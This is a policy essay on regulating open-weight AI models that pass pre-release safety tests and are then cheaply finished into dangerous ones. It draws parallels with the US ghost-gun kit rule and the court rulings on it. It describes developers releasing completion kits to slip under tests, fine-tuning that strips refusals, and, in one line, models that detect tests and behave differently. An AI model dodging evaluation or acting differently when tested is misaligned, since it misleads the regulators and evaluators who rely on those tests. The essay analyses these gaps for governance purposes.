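# Regulating AI models that become dangerous only after someone else finishes them

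## How a model can pass its safety test and become dangerous afterwards

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. Testers check, for example, whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They assume that people will use the same model they tested, which is roughly true if the model stays on the developer's own computers but often isn't if anyone can download it and train it further. A developer could exploit this by publishing a model that falls short of a dangerous ability, along with whatever others need to give it that ability.

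Here, an unfinished model is an AI model that others can make more capable after its release, and completion is the work of doing so. Lawmakers have dealt with unfinished things before, including gun kits, precursor chemicals and parts for export, and some of their approaches may also work for AI.

### How developers build a language model

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. Developers set the weights by training the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, divides this work into stages.

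After collecting and cleaning the data, the developer begins the main training, called pre-training. The training software runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. When asked a question, it may continue the text with more questions instead of answering.

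Post-training turns the base model into something useful. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, selected set of data, such as good answers to questions or a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scores can come from human judges or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Developers usually also teach the model to refuse harmful requests during post-training. Finally, engineers wrap the model in software, known as scaffolding, that lets it browse the web, run programs, keep notes and follow a plan over many steps.

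These stages differ greatly in cost. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned its V3 model on the outputs of another of its models for about $10,000. Other researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from stronger ones. Since January 2025, improvements in capability have come increasingly from the later stages, namely post-training and extra computing at the time of use. Post-training a leading model still takes a lot of labour, but much of it goes into preparing data and finding out what works, and someone who already has the data and the method can skip that part.

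### Open weights

A developer can keep a model's weights private and let people use it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can then watch for misuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and DeepSeek did with R1. These models are called open-weight. People often call them open source, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the developer has usually kept back the training data and much of the code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can change it as they like. Fewer developers publish the weights, data and code together.

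Open weights have large benefits. People can adapt a model to a neglected language, run it without sending private data to a company, and study it in ways a website would not allow. But no one can take back a release, because hosting sites can delete their own copies but not those on other people's machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists monitoring, limits on use, the power to revoke access, and safety updates as things the developer gives up for each downloaded copy. When Özcan and colleagues surveyed the industry in July 2025, it had no common standard for deciding which models were safe to publish this way. One company could publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would have considered too dangerous to open.

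### What testers measure

Pre-release tests measure what a model can do and what it is willing to do. To measure ability, testers give it tasks such as finding flaws in software or answering laboratory questions. To measure willingness, they send it harmful requests, often with tricks for getting round its refusals, and count how many it complies with. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes the usual test material as a mix of synthetic, hand-written and real user prompts, chosen because they are difficult, severe or adversarial.

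On July 8, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US testing body within the standards agency NIST, completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released three weeks earlier. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The full report covers general ability, cyber ability, the security of agents built on the model, and safeguards. CAISI cautions that its safeguard tests measure resistance to manipulative prompts, and that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around the safeguards whatever the score.

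Testing has other problems, such as models sometimes detecting that they are in a test and behaving differently. But even a perfect test of the published model would still miss the danger of unfinished models, because it would measure the model before someone else finishes it.

A developer can publish a model's weights and also supply data, code, instructions or services so that others can complete the model. Testers measure the dangerous ability of the published model, which passes if the result falls below some line. Further training with the developer's resources can then raise the model's ability above that line. Those resources may attract no attention, since a dataset and a script are not a model and testers can't run the test on them. A regulator would want to know the highest dangerous ability that people could give the model with a given amount of time, money, computing power, skill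 and materials. Testing the model as published measures only the ability it has before anyone puts any of these into completing it.

### An invented release

Suppose a developer trains a model using 9×10^25 arithmetic operations, which is above the 10^25 threshold for European rules on the largest models but below the 10^26 threshold for Californian ones. It publishes the weights, which pass the safety test, along with a dataset, a training script and a guide. A buyer can use these to complete the model in 40 hours on 64 rented processors. At $3 per processor-hour, the 2,560 processor-hours cost $7,680. These numbers are illustrative, but the total is of the same order as DeepSeek's reported $10,000.

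Completing the model takes very little computation. If each processor ran at 10^15 operations per second without a pause, which is a generous assumption, the 40 hours would add about 9.2×10^21 operations, roughly one ten-thousandth of what the developer had already used.

The $7,680 covers only processors, not failed attempts, wages or expertise. The guide and the script reduce how much expertise a buyer needs. The dataset may matter most, because a buyer without it would have to collect or generate the right examples, and in some fields an amateur couldn't. The developer can therefore greatly lower the completion cost without changing the weights, and a test of the weights would give the same result either way.

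The doubtful part of the story is that 40 hours of training could add a dangerous ability. It is known that a little more training can stop a model from refusing to use an ability it already has. Teaching it a new ability may be much harder, and how hard probably depends on the ability, such as writing malicious software or growing a pathogen.

### Cases that resemble it

People can get a dangerous model out of a published one in several ways, and most of them involve no trick by the developer.

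The most familiar way is to train a finished model to stop refusing harmful requests. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. In these cases, the model already had the dangerous ability when it was tested, and the later training removed only its refusals. Testers can address this, at least in principle, by removing the refusals themselves before they measure what the model can do.

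A model can also improve after its release because other people develop new ways to improve it. They may write better scaffolding, or train the model on the outputs of a stronger one that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. The developer could not have tested for these improvements and could at most have left a safety margin for them.

Developers publish ordinary base models, which are openly unfinished, so that researchers can study them and companies can build their own assistants on them. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) presents a way to measure how well base models carry out multi-step tasks before any post-training, and finds that the models' ranking stays the same after they all receive the same light fine-tuning. The ranking is useful for predicting which model will probably do better after similar fine-tuning, but a regulator cannot tell from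 it whether any of them will cross a danger threshold, or what heavier training would do.

The subject here is the deliberate case, in which a developer releases an unfinished model and supplies the means to finish it. The other three cases keep coming up because the four are hard to tell apart. Advocates of open science ask developers to publish base models with their data and training code, and Bengio and colleagues list real benefits of sharing those extras. Such a release could contain the same kinds of files as the invented one and differ only in the developer's purpose and perhaps in what the dataset contains. Somebody else might also supply the means of completion, such as a business partner or an enthusiast who posts a recipe the week after release, and it may be hard to say whether the developer arranged this or merely expected it. A single round of fine-tuning can both remove refusals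 and add ability.

A rule based on the publisher's purpose would therefore need evidence from outside the files, such as internal messages. Basing the rule on the cost of completing the model could avoid that need, but it would also catch people who publish base models in good faith.

### Whether anyone has done it

A limited search found no documented release designed to avoid testing in this way, so the problem is a foreseeable gap rather than an established abuse. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a release competently designed to avoid testing would look like generous open science.

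The closest real case is GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that CAISI assessed in July. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training. The gains in hacking ability were large. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks on real software flaws, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On ExploitGym, with a two-hour limit, the new model solved 105 of 869 tasks, up from 29. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from the AI company Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge the new model strong at building complete exploits on its own.

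Z.ai writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. The gain was at least partly deliberate, however. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise cyber tasks to get better at finding vulnerabilities. None of this points to evasion, since Z.ai did the further training itself, announced the result, and set up controlled access for selected security partners. Its model card offers finished weights but no kit for turning GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, and it doesn't give the cost of the post-training, so the case can't show that completion is cheap. It does show how much ability post-training can add to an unchanged base model. CAISI's July results may have been accurate about GLM-5.2, but five weeks later they were a poor guide to what its base model could support.

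Open-weight models are also getting closer to the best closed models, which leaves less for whoever finishes them to add. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on its cyber tests. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

### Why a test result does not cover a model's derivatives

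GLM-5.3 concerns ability, but most of the other recent evidence concerns models' willingness to give harmful answers, and it comes from people who were not trying to make anything dangerous. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models from five families on ordinary tasks raised the average attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer, from 32.21% to 39.91%. The rise is modest, but the rate was already high before fine-tuning.

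The direction of the change is also uncertain. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model scored well below the original in harmfulness on one safety benchmark and above it on another. This makes the *SafeGene* average harder to interpret, because a different choice of benchmarks might have produced a different number. It also weakens the case for relying on the original test, because when two reasonable measurements disagree about whether a derivative has become safer, a measurement taken before the fine-tuning can hardly settle the question.

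Toh and Jain conclude that developers evaluate only one specific version of a model, that a model that passes may have derivatives that would have failed, and that no mechanism exists for evaluating those derivatives before people use them. The experiments they rely on involve removing safety training, so the evidence is stronger for derivatives that stop refusing harmful requests than for derivatives that gain new abilities.

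Testing every derivative individually seems impractical because there are so many. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The variants selected for closer study included some trained on harmful data and some with their refusals removed. Documentation does not make up for the lack of testing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded models on the site. Nearly all had a model card, the page that describes a model, and about three quarters of the 500 had fields on safety. But the safety sections often contained only general disclaimers, without the test methods or the conditions under which safety breaks down, and cards rarely disclosed in any standard way which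 other models had shaped the one described. As a result, people who download a derivative often cannot tell which earlier test, if any, is relevant to it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider the whole range of variants that others might make, and to treat a worst-case test, in which they deliberately fine-tune the model toward harm, as a necessary step before release. OpenAI ran a test of this kind, called malicious fine-tuning, on its gpt-oss models in 2025. How far to push such a test is a matter of judgement. Casper and colleagues argue that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and fine-tuning, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. If something similar is true of adding abilities that a model lacks, then almost any capable base model could be made dangerous with enough work,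 and a testing rule has to specify how much work to assume.

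## The US ghost-gun rule and the Supreme Court's decision on gun kits

Since 1968, American law has counted a weapon as a firearm if someone could "readily" convert it to fire, so the definition depends on how much work remains to make it fire. Companies later sold parts that fell slightly short of the legal definition, along with the tools to finish them. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun laws, wrote a rule to cover those parts, and in 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to it. The rule is the closest legal parallel for an unfinished AI model published with the means to finish it, because ATF may judge a part by what the seller supplies with it.

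### Why sellers left frames unfinished

Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968 after finding that criminals could too easily get untraceable guns. The Act requires businesses that make, import or deal in firearms to have a federal licence, keep sales records and run background checks on private buyers. Makers and importers must also mark each firearm with a serial number. When police recover a gun, ATF can use the number to trace the gun from the factory to the dealer and then to the first private buyer.

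These duties apply only to a "firearm". The definition, which the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) quotes in full, covers four kinds of thing:

- a weapon, "including a starter gun", that will fire, is designed to fire or "may readily be converted" to fire;
- the frame or receiver of any such weapon;
- a silencer;
- a destructive device, such as a grenade.

A starter gun is a pistol that fires blanks to start a race. The frame of a handgun, or the receiver of a rifle or shotgun, is the part that holds the firing mechanism. A 1938 law covered any part of a gun, but the 1968 Act dropped most parts and kept the frame or receiver, so anyone can buy a barrel, a trigger or a magazine without a background check. Control over guns built from parts therefore depends on when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a frame or receiver.

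Sellers of gun kits stopped work on the frame just before the point at which, in their view, it legally became a firearm. According to supporters of the 2022 rule, whose comments ATF summarised in the Federal Register (2022), companies shipped the mostly finished part undrilled, with detailed instructions, and the buyer completed it at home, often within minutes. The trade calls such a part an "80% receiver", a term that federal law does not use and ATF does not accept. Because sellers believed they had sold no firearm, they saw no need for a licence, background check, sales record or serial number. Buyers usually broke no federal law, because people who may lawfully own guns may also make unmarked ones for their own use.

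This business would hardly have worked in 1968, because milling equipment, materials and designs cost too much for most people to make a reliable gun at home. Reinforced plastics and 3D printing changed that. The buyers included hobbyists who enjoyed building the kits, but some commenters complained that companies advertised the lack of a serial number and background check as selling points.

The results were guns without serial numbers, or ghost guns. Police submitted about 1,600 of them to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Some of the rise may reflect better reporting, but local counts also rose. A New York lawyers' group told ATF that police there had recovered 38 ghost guns in 2018 and 220 in 2020. The Federal Register reports that police had submitted roughly 45,240 suspected home-made guns by January 2022, and that ATF traced only about 445 of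 them, or one in a hundred, to a buyer. Most of those traces succeeded only because a dealer happened to have recorded a number engraved on another part, such as the slide.

### What the 2022 rule covers

Before 2022, ATF examined the unfinished part and ignored whatever was sold with it. Its examiners looked at which machining steps remained, since those largely determined how quickly and easily someone could finish the part. An AR-15 receiver did not count as a firearm if the maker had neither milled the cavity for the firing mechanism nor marked where to mill it. A seller could therefore leave the part just short of counting as a firearm and include a tool for finishing it in the same box. Testers who examine only an AI model's published weights leave the same loophole, because they overlook any tools released with the weights.

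Some of the rule's supporters, including California's attorney general, blamed ATF for the spread of ghost guns. They said this happened because the agency had stopped directly assessing how fast a buyer could finish a receiver and, around 2006, started counting machining steps instead. ATF denied any change and described the two approaches as the same test.

ATF proposed the new rule in May 2021 and received 290,031 comments, about 114,400 in favour and 170,550 against, many of them form letters. The rule took effect in August 2022.

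The kit provision adds weapon parts kits to the regulatory definition of a firearm. It applies to a kit that is designed to become a working gun, or that someone can readily complete, assemble, restore or otherwise convert into one. A company that sells such a kit has the same duties as a company that sells finished guns.

The frame provision applies a similar test to a frame or receiver sold on its own. Under ATF's *Definition of Frame or Receiver*, those words include a partly complete, disassembled or nonfunctional frame if it is designed to work as a frame or if someone may readily finish it. To avoid covering raw material, ATF excluded a forging, casting, printing or unmachined body until it is "clearly identifiable as an unfinished component part of a weapon". A block of metal or a bottle of liquid polymer is therefore outside the rule, even if its owner has a machine that could turn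 it into a frame the same day.

Congress had never defined "readily". ATF defined it as a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the quickest or easiest available, and listed eight factors. ATF's *Public Safety Advisory to All Federal Firearms Licensees* (2023) sets them out:

- **Time:** how long the work takes.
- **Ease:** how difficult it is.
- **Expertise:** what knowledge and skill it needs.
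- **Equipment:** what tools it needs.
- **Parts:** whether it needs additional parts, and how easily a person can get them.
- **Expense:** how much it costs.
- **Scope:** how much of the object a person has to change.
- **Feasibility:** whether the work would damage the object or make it malfunction.

Time, expertise, equipment and expense are also most of what it takes to finish a model. ATF gave the factors no weights and set no thresholds in minutes or dollars. It drew the factors from decades of court decisions whose results varied widely.

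| Court and year | Object | Work needed | Did it count as "readily"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit, 1971 | Starter guns | No more than 12 minutes | Yes |
| Eighth Circuit, 2006 | Starter gun | Under an hour, without special knowledge | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit, 2013 | Nonworking gun | 90 minutes, with common parts and welding | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit, 2006 | Rifle | Two hours, with ordinary tools and a welder | Yes |
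| Sixth Circuit, 2006 | Rifle | Up to six hours, with all parts present | Yes |
| Eighth Circuit, 1973 | Machine gun | About eight hours in an equipped machine shop | Yes |
| Washington, D.C. trial court, 1980 | Several weapons | A master gunsmith and $65,000 of equipment | No |

Only the two starter-gun decisions applied the 1968 Act. The others interpreted a similar phrase, "readily restored", in an older law on machine guns and certain other weapons, so they are weaker guides to what the 1968 Act means. Still, they suggest that courts rarely decide a case on the hours of work alone. In 1973 a court accepted a full working day as short enough, but in 1980 the government lost because restoration required rare skill and expensive machinery.

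### Jigs, instructions and separate sales

A jig is a template that clamps onto a part and guides the drill to the right places. It never becomes a piece of the gun, but a novice who has one doesn't need to know where to drill, and that knowledge may be most of the expertise the job requires.

The rule therefore allows ATF's director, when classifying a part, to consider associated templates, jigs, molds, equipment, tools, instructions, guides and marketing materials that the seller sold with the part or "otherwise made available" to the buyer. The examples in ATF's definition show that a blank's classification can depend on what the seller provides with it. A partly complete blank sold with a compatible jig is a frame or receiver, because a person with common hand tools and online instructions may readily finish it. An AR-15 receiver blank with no critical interior areas machined or marked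 is not a receiver if the seller provides no jig, tools or instructions that would make it easy to complete.

ATF justified this by comparing two products. It already treated a blank as a receiver if the maker had indexed it, meaning marked or dimpled it where the holes belong. A maker could instead leave the blank smooth and supply a jig that shows where to drill. The buyer's remaining work is about the same, so ATF saw no reason to treat the two products differently. The argument seems right if the legal test is how easily people can get a gun, but it is less convincing if the test is what the object is, and this became the main objection in court.

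After the rule took effect, some suppliers appeared to respond by selling the part and the jig separately. ATF's 2023 advisory calls this structuring and describes several forms of it. A supplier might ship the two in different boxes or on different days, use a straw purchaser (someone who buys on another's behalf), or set up a second company to sell the jigs. Two independent suppliers might also agree that one will sell blanks and the other tools. ATF says it will assess the part together with everything the supplier makes available to the same customers, including through companies that are separate only on paper. If a buyer could readily finish the part with those items, the supplier must sell it as a firearm.

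Under the advisory, web links in a seller's marketing materials to jigs or instructions also count, even those from other vendors. ATF had been more cautious eight months earlier. In a short answer about a part packaged with a web address for tools or instructions, the agency said only that it would have to look at the facts of each case (*Does an unfinished frame or receiver that the seller/transferor packages*, 2022).

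This approach is relevant to unfinished models because ATF can classify a part without proving why the seller arranged its sales as it did. The classification depends on what the buyer can get from the seller and how easy that makes it to finish the part. Intent matters later, if prosecutors want to show that the seller wilfully broke the law or conspired with someone else to break it. Classifying parts this way reduces the need for internal messages and other evidence of purpose, but a case against two companies working together still depends on proving their agreement.

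The approach is also weaker when the sellers have no connection to each other, as when one company sells a bare blank and another sells a jig that happens to fit it. The advisory concerns suppliers who coordinate, control both businesses or send customers to the tools. A seller who does none of this, and merely benefits from the other company's product, seems to fall outside it. The AI equivalent would be an enthusiast posting a training recipe a week after somebody else releases a model.

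The rule also does not regulate information by itself. Some commenters asked ATF to cover computer design files, which can direct a 3D printer or milling machine to make a frame. ATF declined, explaining in the Federal Register that the 1968 Act does not regulate the information people use to manufacture firearms. Someone who knowingly supplies such files to an unlicensed gun business could still be guilty of aiding a crime. Otherwise, publishing instructions on their own remains legal, and they matter under the rule only when they accompany an object already recognisable as part of a gun. In that case, they can make the object a firearm in law.

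### The Supreme Court's argument

Gun makers, home gunsmiths and others sued before ATF could enforce the rule. A federal trial court in Texas struck it down, and the Fifth Circuit appeals court largely agreed. It held that no parts kit could be a firearm, however complete, and that the law did not cover a frame until someone had finished it.

The Supreme Court reversed that judgment on March 26, 2025, by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion for the majority tests the Fifth Circuit's claim against a single product, the "Buy Build Shoot" kit from a company called Polymer80, which contained everything a buyer needed to build a semiautomatic pistol. The argument runs as follows:

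1. A kit is a firearm under the weapons part of the definition if it is a "weapon" and if it will fire, is designed to fire or is readily convertible to fire.
2. People often use the word for a manufactured object when the object is unfinished, provided its purpose is obvious.
3. The Act itself counts a starter gun as a weapon, before anyone has converted it.
4. A starter gun has a deliberately blocked barrel, so it neither fires bullets nor is designed to. It can only be in the definition because someone can readily convert it.
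5. A person with no specialised knowledge can convert a starter gun in less than an hour, with a power tool from a hardware store.
6. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the "Buy Build Shoot" kit built a gun from it in 21 minutes, with common tools and instructions from YouTube.
7. The kit is therefore a weapon that someone can readily convert, and so it is a firearm.

Gorsuch supports the point about language with everyday examples. A novelist may ask a friend to read her new novel when she has only a draft. Someone just back from IKEA may say he bought a table, though it will take hours to assemble. A rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. Gorsuch adds that Congress could have covered only weapons that fire, but it also included weapons designed to fire and weapons that people can readily convert to fire. Those words would add little if a weapon had to be complete.

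The starter gun is a more useful comparison than the novel or the table because it provides a measurement. Courts had struggled with "readily" for decades, but Congress had named the starter gun and a court had already recorded how long it took to convert. The 21-minute figure for the kit came from a single test by the agency defending the rule, which is thin evidence, but even a buyer who took twice as long would finish well within the hour. The Supreme Court also found that the kit needed no more effort, expertise or specialised equipment than the starter gun did.

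The comparison with a starter gun shows that a product no harder to finish than a starter gun is readily convertible, but it does not settle whether a product that takes three hours is too hard to finish to qualify.

The majority needed a separate argument for frames, because the words "readily be converted" appear only in the part of the definition about weapons. Its example was another Polymer80 product, a plastic pistol frame that differed from a finished one mainly by a few tabs. A novice could remove the tabs and drill the remaining holes in minutes. The majority reasoned that "frame", like "table", can describe an unfinished object. It noted that elsewhere the Act requires a serial number on the frame of every firearm, including some weapons whose frames are incomplete. ATF had also treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades, and the challengers had said in court that they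 did not object to that practice, a concession the majority considered nearly decisive.

### Why the Court set no outer limit

If an unfinished pistol can be a weapon, someone has to decide how unfinished it can be and still count as one. The majority compared the difficulty to the puzzle of the heap of sand, in which removing one grain at a time eventually leaves no heap, yet it is hard to name the grain that made the difference. Some things are clearly too incomplete, as a few lines of prose are not a novel and a pile of logs is not a table. Some kits must likewise be too incomplete, or too hard to put together, to be fairly called readily convertible weapons, but the Supreme Court did not say which ones.

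The Court could stop there because the challengers had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as written, before the government has applied it to any particular product. They argued that the Act could never cover a parts kit or an unfinished frame, so one kit and one frame that it did cover were enough to defeat their claim. The government had argued that a rule can survive a facial challenge even if some applications of it are unlawful. The challengers did not dispute this in their briefs, so the majority accepted it for this case.

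The Court also left the treatment of jigs undecided. The challengers had objected that ATF should not consider jigs, tools and instructions when deciding whether an unfinished part is a frame. Gorsuch answered that if this is a problem at all, "it is one for another day". This may be the decision's most important gap for AI, because the Court has not approved the part of the rule that most resembles a control on the means of completion. The majority's reasoning about kits gives a little support for counting jigs, since it measured how long the kit took to finish as sold, and Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent notes that the kit included jigs. But the majority never discussed whether jigs should count. Lower courts still had to deal with the rule's limits, and a ruling in August 2026 went against its test.

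### The dissents and the replies

Thomas thought the majority had rewritten the Act. He argued that Congress used expansive language for weapons, silencers and destructive devices but not for frames, so the word "frame" naturally excludes an object that someone must first convert into one. ATF had taken the same position in January 2021, when it told a court that an unfinished frame does not become a firearm simply because someone can readily convert it.

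The majority replied that the word "frame" can cover some unfinished frames even without the word "readily", just as "table" can cover some unfinished tables. It added that the Act refers to the frame of "any such weapon", which includes weapons that are not yet ready to fire. This reply works for the Polymer80 frame, with its few plastic tabs. It would be harder to apply to a blank that needs a jig before a novice can do anything with it, and the absence of "readily" from the text might matter more in that case.

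Thomas reproduced a photograph of two equally unfinished receivers, one of them beside a jig and some drill bits. Under the rule, only the one with the tools was a firearm, and he could not see how things that will never be part of a receiver could change what the receiver is. ATF answers that the tools let a buyer finish it faster. That is a good answer under a law about ease of conversion, but "frame or receiver" on its face names an object. A legislature could avoid this dispute by writing the accompanying tools into the statute. Congress did something close to this when it defined destructive devices to include combinations of parts from which someone can readily assemble one.

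Thomas also denied that a kit is a weapon. He wrote that an unfinished kit is no more useful in a fight than the block of metal that ATF exempts, and that a weapon must at least have a working frame. The majority found no such requirement in the Act. It reasoned that a gun missing only one easily added screw in its frame would surely be readily convertible, and that some kits could come with a finished frame.

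He regarded the starter gun as an exception that Congress had added by name, and so as no guide to how the law treats other objects. This is a serious objection to using the starter gun as proof that unfinished things are weapons. It is a weaker objection to the time comparison, because even an exceptional item on the list has to fire, be designed to fire or be readily convertible. The hour it takes to convert a starter gun is therefore still some evidence of what Congress meant by "readily".

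Thomas warned that if an object already counts as whatever someone can easily turn it into, millions of AR-15 owners might be committing a crime. The older law on machine guns also covers a machine gun's frame or receiver, and a lower-court judge had observed that people can convert an AR-15 to automatic fire with pieces of metal as flimsy as a coat hanger. The majority answered that the two laws have different wording and purposes, and that the government itself says AR-15 receivers are not machine-gun receivers. This resolves the worry for now, though it relies partly on the government's word. Any rule based on conversion still faces the general problem that many lawful things can easily be made into unlawful ones. If the rule considers only how easy the conversion is, it will catch products that many people own for other reasons.

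Thomas would have applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. He cited a 1992 case about a company that sold a pistol with a kit that could convert it into a short-barrelled rifle. The Supreme Court had found the tax law on such rifles ambiguous and ruled for the company. In *VanDerStok* the majority saw no ambiguity about whether the Act covers some kits, even if borderline cases might raise doubts.

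Justice Samuel Alito dissented on procedural grounds. He accepted that the rule was lawful for both of the majority's examples, which he described as an "all-but-assembled" kit and a nearly complete frame. He would have joined the majority if a facial challenge required proof that the rule could never apply lawfully, but he did not think the challengers had agreed to that standard. The government had raised it in one paragraph of its brief, and nobody had asked the challengers about it during oral argument. He feared that agencies would now win almost every such case, since even a badly overreaching rule has some lawful applications.

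Thomas illustrated the same concern with an invented law that defines motorcycles as two-wheeled motor vehicles with pedals. In his example, an agency declares that the term includes any motorised vehicle. That definition is plainly wrong, yet it would survive if it only had to be right about some vehicles. The Supreme Court declined to settle the point because the parties had not argued it. The decision therefore gives less support to ATF's eight factors than the seven-to-two vote might suggest. It establishes that a regulator may treat some unfinished things as finished under this statute, and the Court's examples were very nearly finished.

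### Whether sellers had fair warning

Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but worried about people who try to obey the rule and break it by mistake. He wrote that some kits are firearms and some are not, and that "the line is not entirely clear", while the penalties include prison. For the requirements on licences, records and serial numbers, he noted that the Act punishes only wilful violations. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, so an honest mistake about the line is a defence.

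For background checks, by contrast, the Act punishes anyone who acts "knowingly", which generally means knowing the facts and not necessarily the law. A seller who knew what was in the box could therefore be guilty even if they believed in good faith that it was not a firearm. Kavanaugh noted that the government had said in court it would probably not charge such a seller. If it did, he thought the seller might have a constitutional argument based on lack of fair notice.

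Justice Sonia Sotomayor considered the worry unfounded. She wrote that gun businesses had lived with the Act for more than half a century, but some had now designed products to get around it. Any company in doubt could send its product to ATF and ask, and she added that failing to ask might suggest wilfulness.

ATF's record with such requests gives each of them some support. By March 2023 the agency had issued about 40 letters on partly complete AR-type receivers submitted on their own, and had classified roughly half as firearms. Companies could evidently get an answer, but they could not easily have predicted it. They presumably submit only the doubtful products, though, so the even split is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

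A letter also applies only to the exact sample that ATF examined, and the company must submit any jig, instructions or marketing materials that go with the part. If the company later changes the part or those materials, it needs to make a new submission to get a valid classification. The 2022 rule cancelled every earlier finding that an unfinished frame was not a firearm, so companies with favourable letters on those parts could no longer rely on them.

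## The 2026 ruling against the ghost-gun test, and the turn to controlling printers

On August 17, 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that ATF's rule is unconstitutional because it gives people too little warning of which unfinished parts count as firearms. He had struck down the same rule once before, on the ground that ATF had no authority to write it, but the Supreme Court reversed that judgment. The new ruling matters for AI because any law about models that others can easily finish also has to specify how easy finishing must be for the law to apply.

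### Who sued and what they won

Only two plaintiffs remained when the case came back from the Supreme Court: Defense Distributed, which sells products for making guns at home, and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group (Crump, 2026, *Federal Judge Rules ATF Frame-and-Receiver Rule Unconstitutional in Defense Distributed Case*). Judge O'Connor declared ATF's definitions of a covered kit and a covered frame unconstitutional, and barred the government from enforcing them against either plaintiff or the foundation's current and future members.

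The injunction covers four Defense Distributed products. Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* lists them as the M1911 80% frames and the G80 build kit, unfinished receiver and grip module. Everyone else must still follow the rule. CAT Outdoors' *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* (2026) points out that a hobbyist can apparently get the injunction's protection for these products by joining the foundation. The injunction doesn't protect a rival company with a nearly identical frame.

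The plaintiffs lost three other claims, under the law on how agencies make rules. O'Connor found that ATF had adequately explained its change of position by citing new technology and crime figures.

### The vagueness argument

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts infer that a law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if its standards are so loose that officials can enforce it as they please.

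O'Connor found both faults in the rule. ATF's list of eight factors for judging whether someone can "readily" finish a part is open-ended, and no factor has a fixed weight or limit. O'Connor wrote that the test comes down to "guesswork and intuition". Suppose a machinist could finish a frame in half an hour, but a novice would need a day and $500 of tools. The seller could work through all eight factors and still not know whether the frame is a firearm.

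The rule has a similar problem with raw material, which ATF exempts until it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon. O'Connor objected that metal or plastic therefore becomes regulated "at some unknown point" between an unformed block and a finished gun, and concluded that the decision is "left to the subjective determination of the ATF".

According to Crump, a major issue was ATF's power to consider jigs, templates, instructions and marketing materials. A person therefore cannot tell a part's legal status by examining the part alone. This complaint seems weak from a seller, who knows what is in the box, but it is stronger from someone who gets the part second-hand or a seller whose website links to another company's guide.

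### The defence of "readily"

ATF had answered most of these points when it issued the rule. In the Federal Register, it argued that due process requires fair notice but not certainty, and quoted the Supreme Court's 1972 remark that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language". Someone who sells a kit that needs only minor work has fair notice that the law may cover it. The rule includes worked examples, and a company in doubt can send ATF a sample. ATF also argued that anyone who finds the statutory terms unclear is objecting to the statute, not the rule.

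The agency could cite decades of decisions in its favour. In 1971 two appeals courts rejected claims that the 1968 Act was too vague to cover readily convertible starter guns, and other courts later upheld "readily restored" in the older law on machine guns. In the closest precedent, from 2015, the Second Circuit appeals court considered a New York ban on magazines that could be readily converted to hold more than ten rounds. The challengers argued that whether a magazine is readily convertible depends on the knowledge, skill and tools of the person converting it. The court was unpersuaded, because similar wording had been in federal law since 1994 and nobody had shown that it caused confusion.

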